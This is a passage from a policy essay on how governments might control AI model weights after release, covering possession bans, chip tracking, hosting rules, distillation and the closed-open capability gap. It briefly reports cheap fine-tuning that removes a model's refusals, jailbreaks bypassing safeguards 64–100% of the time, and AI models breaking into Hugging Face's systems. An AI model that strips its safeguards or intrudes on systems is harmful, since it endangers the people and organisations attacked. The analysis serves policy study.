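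A third option is to punish possession only when the holder intends to use the item for a crime, as British fraud law does. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can get up to five years in prison for possessing any article for use in a fraud, and "article" includes programs and data. A laptop or a list of names can qualify if the prosecution proves that the holder intended to use it for fraud. Legislators could similarly punish people who possess a general-purpose model in order to build a weapon with it. Such a law would not criminalize the hospitals and hobbyists, and police could make an arrest before anyone got hurt. But it would not reduce the number of copies, and the police would need evidence of the plan, which in many cases would already support a charge of conspiracy or attempt.

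Platforms could at first block the most popular copies of a banned model with an ordinary hash, which identifies an unaltered file of weights. But weights have no equally well-established equivalent of PhotoDNA, which recognizes known images even after small edits, so a fine-tuned or compressed copy could go undetected.

| File | Lawful uses | Legal risk of holding it | Value of a partial removal |
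|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption software, 1990s | Very many | None within the United States | Low, since serious users kept it |
| Gun blueprint | Few in Australia, more in the United States | Up to 14 years in New South Wales | Some, since fewer people can print the gun |
| Child abuse image | Almost none | Prison in most countries | High, since each copy harms the victim |
| Model fine-tuned for such images | Almost none | Up to 5 years in the UK, once in force | High, since fewer users make fewer images |
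| Capable general-purpose model | Very many | Usually none | Depends on the harm |

The last entry in the table matters most for AI. As with abuse images, the total harm from using a general-purpose model for fraud, harassment or fake nudes roughly follows the number of people doing it. A ban that removed the model from 95% of users could prevent a lot of this harm, although it would also take the model away from the honest majority. The risk that one person uses the model to kill thousands depends instead on how many determined people still have it, and a ban is least likely to reach them.

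### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the best-known American proposal for banning general-purpose models on 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also have banned joint research and exports of American AI to China. Commentators widely read the import ban as covering downloads. Violators would have faced the penalties for breaking export-control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual.

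The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. American officials have since discussed disclosure rules rather than a ban.

If the bill had passed, it would have met few of the conditions that help bans on abuse images work. R1 had many lawful uses, and its licence let anyone copy, alter and sell it. Microsoft began offering R1 to its business customers on the day Hawley introduced the bill. American companies would certainly have stopped using the model if the law had required it. But the ban covered imports, so it did not clearly outlaw copies that Americans already had, and giving the file to another American would not have counted as importing it. Americans without a copy would have had 180 days to download one before the ban took effect.

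DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China, which was part of the concern in Washington. People who ran the downloaded weights on an American computer sent DeepSeek nothing, so a rule against the app would have addressed this concern without restricting possession of the weights.

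## What can still be controlled after release

Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and the chips that run large models are still scarce physical objects that a government can seize. A government that cannot control the weights might therefore control the chips, or the companies through which most people use the model.

### The hardware a copy needs

A model's memory use is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bits that store each one. A trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each fill 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory. A standard server holds eight of them, with 1,128 GB in total, so the model fits in one server and leaves 128 GB for the requests it is handling. At 4 bits each, the same parameters need 500 GB and fit on four chips.

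Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger than that. According to the developer's description, *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters at about 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 TB. The files take up 1.56 TB. One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 ran on two H200 servers, with 16 chips in all, and was ready to answer questions 13 minutes after being started.

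People who want to run K3 can rent the servers instead of buying them. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, advertised H200s at $2.60 an hour each, so 16 of them cost about $42 an hour, or about $2,000 for a weekend. In November 2026, a competitor, Spheron, listed a newer eight-chip server that can run K3 by itself for about $54 an hour.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running one. Barnett's figure for training is 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while one server holds eight. A cluster of that size uses as much electricity as a town and runs for weeks, so inspectors would know roughly where to look and have time to get there. Barnett adds that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes inspection easier.

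Monitoring inference is much harder, because an eight-chip server could be in any company's basement. Thousands of businesses run such servers all day for lawful reasons, and a harmful job may take an hour and look the same from outside. Barnett describes two approaches. Inspectors could try to detect prohibited work, such as designing a biological weapon, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to cover every cluster large enough to run the dangerous model, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Even that would miss small models because, as Gomes points out, free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on home computers.

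### Kimi K3 and Washington's options

The American debate over Chinese open-weight models shows which controls a government considers when it can't recall a file. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and at first offered only hosted access. Four days later Axios reported the options the Trump administration was considering, which ChinaTechNews.com summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Officials had looked at putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. They had also discussed restricting government purchases, warning businesses about security risks, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable if those systems were compromised. The Commerce Department had earlier drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models, but officials who feared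 they would harm innovation stopped them. One source said the administration now wanted something "slower and more durable" than a ban.

The weights became public on 27 July, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. So Moonshot was probably still the only holder for a week after the Axios report. That week was the last good opportunity to stop K3 from spreading, but no American agency could order Moonshot, a Chinese company, to keep the weights private.

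On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, in this case by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. He also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that sanctions and Entity List designations could be "on the table". According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

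The Entity List would have done little about K3 itself. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, explains that it restricts exports to the listed company and does not stop an American from downloading a public model. The ChinaTechNews.com article instead describes a listing as a way to block American access to a developer's technology, but the case of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, supports Stout. Zhipu is already on the list, yet anyone can download its newest model, which a US standards agency called the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported both facts in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China. A listing can make it harder for a developer to get American chips for its next model, but people who already have the current one can keep using it.

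### Sellers and renters of chips

Congress is close to tightening the rules on chip sales. On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three bills. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries. Another would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The third covers the machines that make chips.

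These bills would mainly affect training. In one smuggling case Gomes cites, a network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, half of Barnett's lower estimate of the number needed to train a frontier model. The same chips could run more than 300 copies of K3, so smuggling too limited to undermine a control on training can still defeat a control on inference.

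Companies that rent out chips could check their customers' identities, as banks do. This would cover people who can't afford a server, but not those who own one or rent abroad, and it might not stop a well-organised group. Stout recounts that Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Barnett would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards rented computing, so that the hardware stays in large data centres. Hospitals and banks that run models on their own machines to keep data private would lose much of that privacy.

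### Controls built into the chips

Some researchers want to build enforcement of the rules into chips. The usual proposal relies on attestation, in which each chip uses its own secret key to sign a statement about what it is running. Others can check the signature, and the chip limits its speed if it can't show that the work is permitted. Gomes argues that with such safeguards, weights could circulate widely without escaping oversight, which matters to him because most countries cannot train leading models and depend on published ones. He does not think hardware is enough by itself and would combine it with safety tests, international standards and legal liability.

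Location tracking is the part closest to adoption. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it has since announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its own tracking software, which makes the industry's objection hard to believe.

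Even supporters of tracking might worry about the bill's weaknesses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone who admits to having no legal background, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of tracking, which smugglers could prepare for if they knew when to expect them. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would cover only chips in foreign countries.

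A chip's location does not reveal which model it is running. To block K3, a chip would have to recognise it even after fine-tuning or compression, or block every model that a regulator had not approved. An approved list is harder to evade, but Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and the regulator would have to decide on each new variant. A government that ran such a list would also gain great power over what people may do with their own computers. Gomes acknowledges that hardware governance must address civil liberties and the chips already in use. Barnett, who wants governments to fund the technology, says it must get past prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

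Stout objects to controlling chips. In his view, export controls are an expensive way to slow Chinese companies down, and they push those companies towards domestic suppliers. He cites a study of a 2007 American export rule. The study found that the rule reduced the targeted imports in the short term but also led the Chinese companies affected to spend more on research and file more patents. If China makes enough of its own chips, American tracking rules will not apply to most of the chips there. Yet Stout also recommends monitoring physical infrastructure, so he objects more to export bans than to keeping track of hardware.

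Even a good mechanism would come too late for models like K3, because people can already run them on chips that lack it. It could still help with a future model that runs only on newer hardware, at least until that model's hardware needs fall.

### Hosts and download platforms

Most people who use an open-weight model never handle the file. They send requests to a company that hosts the model, which can monitor those requests as any provider can. Stout suggests that companies which provide access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", meaning those who can prevent a harm most cheaply. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic said that new defences on its own models had cut by 90 to 99% the reasoning text that outsiders could extract for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic acknowledged that these defences cost it revenue and could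 disrupt legitimate customers.

The liability order discussed in July would have given hosts of Chinese models a strong reason to test or drop them. It would have affected the many customers who lack the money or skill to run a large model, but not anyone with their own server or an account with a foreign host. It could also have weakened oversight. Airbnb told Reuters that its Chinese models run only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. If those providers stopped offering the models, a company in Airbnb's position could download the same weights and run them without outside oversight. Gomes expects users to shift in this way whenever governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative.

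Download platforms have even less control. Takedowns can put off casual users, as the earlier withdrawals suggest, but K3's page also links to ModelScope, a Chinese download site that an American order would not reach. An American ban on downloading would also face legal trouble. The emergency-powers law behind many US sanctions exempts informational materials, and Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A commentary in Just Security argues that export controls on American open models would force developers to check who was downloading, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home.

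### Business users

Large companies are the easiest users to regulate, because they have auditors, contracts and a reputation to protect. They also use Chinese models heavily. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House investigation's finding that these models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year. Airbnb's assistant handled about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. The delivery company DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

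Two bills would restrict which AI models the government itself can buy and use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, and Zhou reports that it also covers models substantially derived from the banned ones through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A supplier couldn't avoid that ban by renaming the file, but enforcing it would still require someone to find out where a model came from. For example, the public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Kimi model only after an independent developer identified it.

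For this reason the House committees recommended an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. It is one of the 12 proposals that Smalley (2026) summarises in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen compared the problem to Chinese telephone equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks, but conceded that a model's descendants are far harder to trace.

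The disclosure plan that Reuters reported in November would burden companies less. Companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites, and officials hoped the embarrassment would discourage them from using the models. But customers would learn little from a bare disclosure, because it would be the same for a modified model as for an unmodified one. Reuters' own parent company, for example, uses Qwen, but says in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that it substantially retrained the model and runs it entirely on its own systems.

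### What the United States has adopted

By early December 2026, the government had adopted very little of this.

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies exporting to a listed developer | No new action reported over distillation |
| Security warning | Nobody | Agencies issued one on distillation in September |
| Hosting liability | American hosts of Chinese models | No order reported |
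| Federal and defence procurement bans | Agencies and their suppliers | In bills that have not become law |
| Disclosure | Companies using Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Chip tracking | Exporters of advanced chips | Due to join the defence bill |

The FIREWALL Act comes closest to a recall, since it would require agencies to remove the banned models from their systems. None of the other measures would require anyone to delete a file. Even if all the measures took effect tomorrow, a hobbyist or criminal who downloaded K3 in July would still have it.

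These measures are still useful. Officials worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers and about insecure code in American products, and both problems shrink as large companies switch to other models. A procurement ban can completely protect the Pentagon's software however many copies of K3 exist elsewhere, but it does not stop someone from using one of those copies to hurt people.

### Punishing the harmful act

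Conduct offences apply to an attacker whichever model they use, and they don't restrict honest users. Breaking into a bank is a crime whether the intruder uses K3, an older program or no AI at all. But an attacker can cheaply remove a model's safeguards first. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report estimated that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

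Punishment is often an adequate response to theft and fraud. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. After such an attack, banks can refund customers and fix the flaws that let the intruder in, and a conviction may deter the next intruder.

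Prosecution is a much poorer remedy for an attack that kills thousands. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that by August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all disclosed models whose biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. Those companies' leading models were closed, but open models with similar abilities have tended to follow within a year. A person willing to release a pathogen may expect to die or escape detection, so prison is a weak deterrent. Civil liability is weaker still, because it mainly influences companies with something to lose.

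Police can intervene before an attack because preparing one can already be a crime, as attempt or conspiracy. An attacker also still needs materials and equipment, which suppliers can refuse to sell and police can seize. But police can act only between the first suspicious step and the attack. The provider of a hosted model may notice an attacker's questions and report them. Nobody else sees the questions if the model runs on a private server, so the first warning may be an order for laboratory supplies, if the supplier finds it odd enough to report.

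## How long secure custody can last

Even if a developer never loses a copy of its weights, other developers can eventually train models with the same abilities without access to those weights. Perfect custody therefore only delays the spread of an ability, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time.

Competitors can train an equivalent model from scratch, which gets cheaper every year as algorithms improve, or they can train one on the original model's answers, a method called distillation. Smaller models with similar abilities tend to follow, and many people already own a computer that can run them.

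### Cheaper training

Training gets cheaper because chips perform more operations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as:

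p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year. They call this the performance effect, and it helps the richest developers as much as anyone.

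If a model needs a certain level of performance to find serious flaws in software, the biggest spender reaches that level first. Some years later a medium-sized company can afford to train such a model, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the biggest spender has a much better one. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the leaders to keep discovering new abilities first, including dangerous ones, while older abilities spread.

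A lead in performance helps a company sell AI, because customers compare models, but it is much less useful to a government worried about pathogens. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous after the leading developer has built a better model, unless the better model helps with the defence.

Some worrying AI tools take relatively little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. They think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. Guarding the weights of the largest general-purpose models would not slow the spread of such tools.

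### A formula for the delay

A simple formula estimates how long a newcomer with a smaller budget has to wait:

t = ln(C/B) / ln g

C is the number of operations used to train the original model, B is the number the newcomer can run, and g is the factor by which better algorithms cut the required number each year. After t years, training an equivalent model takes C/g^t operations, and the newcomer can build one once that number falls to B.

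If the original took 10^26 operations and the newcomer can afford 10^24, the requirement has to fall to a hundredth. At g = 3 it falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two, and it reaches a hundredth after 4.2 years. The delay is much shorter if g is higher or the newcomer is richer:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Newcomer affords a tenth | Newcomer affords a hundredth | Newcomer affords a thousandth |
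|---|---|---|---|
| g = 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| g = 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| g = 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A leading developer would have to spend heavily on computing to extend the delay. At g = 6, using ten times as much computing for its next model keeps that model out of a given newcomer's reach for only another 1.3 years.

The formula holds the newcomer's computing budget constant, which favors the leader. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with g = 3, this cuts the dollar cost by a factor of 3.9 a year and shortens the delay from 4.2 years to 3.4. If the newcomer also doubled its spending every year, the delay would be 2.2 years. The delay would be longer if the newcomer did not know about the better algorithms,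 and Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers have become reluctant to publish theirs.

### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ

Barnett cites published estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. Several methods give values near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. It also quotes a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

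The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a statistical model to put the results of many tests on a single scale of ability. As a check, the researchers looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing. Those cases implied yearly gains from 2 to 400, with a median of around 10, but the researchers called this check quite unreliable.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI, where Barnett works, gives the highest estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an ability falls once somebody has reached it, which is the rate the formula needs. Another way of summarising the same data gives 16× per year instead of 60×, and the writer expected 20× for the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

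In the discussion below the full post, critics called the estimate too high and questioned starting from models like xAI's Grok. The reply was that gains were also fast at levels of ability where the data include no such model. Even so, Epoch AI's data show that one such model can be very misleading. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Less than seven months later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about 1/86 as much computing. Comparing the two models implies an implausible yearly efficiency gain of about 3,000-fold. More likely, Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, the estimate of its computing is wrong, or Moonshot benefited from something besides better algorithms.

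Better data may be part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from improvements in data quality. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten.

Small newcomers may also gain less than the averages suggest. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of experiments by MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the past decade's gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Among the innovations tested, those that help equally at every size improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without growth in computing. If so, a newcomer with a fixed budget has to wait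 longer than the formula predicts.

### Learning from the leader's answers

The formula assumes that newcomers work alone, but they can also learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a hosted model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can work even if the weights stay secure, because it requires only the answers, which the leader sells to customers.

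In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million or more exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. At an assumed 5 cents per exchange, the whole collection would have cost $800,000, or 4% of what Arcee spent on its model. The exchange and account counts come from Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

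The evidence about Kimi K3, which the White House science adviser said Moonshot had distilled from an Anthropic model, is more ambiguous. British and American government testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026). K3 never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they liked, whereas the best models produced one for 20 of the flaws on average.

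The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that these results support the allegation. Closed models often refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about writing them. But K3 could have got the same scores if Moonshot had put less effort into its hacking skills.

Providers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the text in which a model works through a problem, since that text is especially useful for training. These defences can fail, however. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move this reasoning text between models. A developer could prevent distillation completely by denying outsiders any access, but it could not then sell the model's answers.

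### Models on ordinary computers

The largest open models need a server, so few people can run them at home, but smaller models catch up fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that the best models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year. At 4 bits per parameter, a 31-billion-parameter model such as Google's Gemma 4 31B takes up about 16 GB, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

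Controls on servers and data-centre chips therefore also work only for a limited time. They might keep an ability from hobbyists while only very large models have it, but perhaps for only a year after the first such model appears. The delay could be longer for abilities that depend on broad knowledge, such as those in biology. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model did well at code and mathematics but knew much less than the larger one, a difference that may not show up in tests of reasoning.

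Barnett worries about a later stage, when a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, not just run one. He thinks control through computing power would probably become infeasible then. A good gaming card performs very roughly 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year running continuously. By the formula, it would take about 9.5 years at g = 3, 5.8 years at g = 6 and 2.5 years at g = 60 before such a card could train a model that takes 10^26 operations today. The card's limited memory would probably lengthen the wait.

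### The measured gap between closed and open models

Release dates give a more direct measure of how long an ability stays exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) pairs each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on a combined index of tests. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

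The 64-day figure matters more for custody than the 93-day one because it measures how long only closed models offered the abilities of Fable 5.1, as far as the index captures them. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so it has shown no steady trend.

Other researchers have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI's index of general ability showed an average gap of four months in early 2026, compared with three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Its result was close to Epoch AI's, although Mozilla campaigns for open AI.

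Hacking ability has been tested the most carefully. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, used 70 separate tasks and several simulated computer networks. One network had about 20 machines and required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the tasks and one almost seven months older on that network. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on a combined index of hacking tests.

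| Measurement | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these gaps are shorter than the one-year upper limit given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For example, Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for selected partners in June 2026, but anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

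The best open models trail the leaders by months, rather than the one to four years the formula gives, because their developers have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' resources. At g = 6, a newcomer would be four months behind if it had just over half the original computing budget, or if it had less but also learned from the leading model's answers. The developers of the best open models also choose to publish their weights. If they stopped, a small group that wanted an equivalent model would have to train or steal one, and the formula's longer delays would matter again.

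The gap is also measured from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that keeps a new model to itself for six months could therefore have a total delay of nearly a year, if nobody steals the weights and rivals don't speed up.

### What a delay is worth

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that governments should use such delays to make society more resilient, rather than try to stop AI abilities from spreading. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she called the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Since the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling, preventing its spread would take more and more intrusive control.

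Software security is the best example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave only trusted defenders access to it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The restricted release therefore gave defenders about four months to look for vulnerabilities before an open-weight model had similar abilities.

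But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an AI model could build attacks before then. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before it sends them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. Defenders who find thousands of flaws during a delay could therefore put people who update slowly at greater risk, unless software makers also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

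Providers can also learn from how people use a hosted model. If fraudsters discover a new trick in the first month, the provider may notice it in its records and warn the banks. Providers lose this source of warning once fraudsters can run an equally capable open model themselves.

People disagree about whether defenders can adapt quickly enough. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company had used an open model to help defend itself when OpenAI models broke into its systems in July 2026. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different victims, since large technology companies can deploy a new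 defence within days, while many hospitals run old equipment that nobody has updated for years.

The case for relying on adaptation is weakest where no defence could be ready in time. The fastest vaccine development in history, for Covid-19, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. A gap of four to seven months is too short even for that, and scientists can't start on a vaccine against an engineered pathogen before they know what it is. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Amodei opposes a ban on open models but is terrified of cyber and biological attacks in which the attacker has a structural advantage.

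The gap between open and closed models in biology may also be small. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its open model gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

Some biological defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Within a few months, governments could buy masks, and more DNA suppliers could start screening orders for dangerous sequences. Better ventilation in public buildings would reduce the spread of almost any airborne disease, but installing it would take many years.

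## Why the rules must apply before release

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can usually identify everyone who holds them. It can require a test, send an inspector or forbid the release, and each measure covers every copy. A rule can apply when the developer trains the model, stores the weights, evaluates the model or decides whether to publish.

| Point | Usual trigger | What a rule can miss |
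|---|---|---|
| Training | Computing used, such as 10^26 operations | Capable models that took less computing |
| Custody | Holding the weights of a model above that size | Rivals who train their own, and owners who publish |
| Evaluation | A planned release | Abilities that only later methods bring out |
| Release | Offering the weights to outsiders | Leaks, thefts and developers abroad |

### Training and custody

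Rules about training usually depend on computing power, because a developer plans it in advance and can measure it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to anyone who has started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A model above it counts as a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

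Both thresholds miss highly capable models trained with little computing. Kimi K2.5 outscored the far more costly Grok 4, yet Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. The Commission can bring a model below its threshold under the rules by designating it. California's legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state must review its definitions every year from 2027. Lowering the threshold enough to cover biology tools like AlphaFold, which took 10^20 operations to train, would also cover a great many harmless models.

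A ban on training is the only one of these rules that leaves no weights to steal, and Barnett favours it for the most dangerous models. It is also the hardest to apply to the right models, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it is trained.

Custody rules apply once there are weights to guard. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan that covers securing unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a theft may therefore not have to report it to the state until somebody gets hurt, even though police have the best chance of containing the file in the first few hours.

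The US export rule of January 2025 was much stricter about storage. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces its conditions for approved data centres abroad. The data centres had to keep advanced weights on devices that no other organisation used, build server rooms without windows, have either roving guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response, and limit how fast data could leave. If a connection's normal output was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface. For a 1-terabyte file, that threshold is about half a megabit per second. But the conditions exempt "intentional publication".

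### Testing the model an attacker would make

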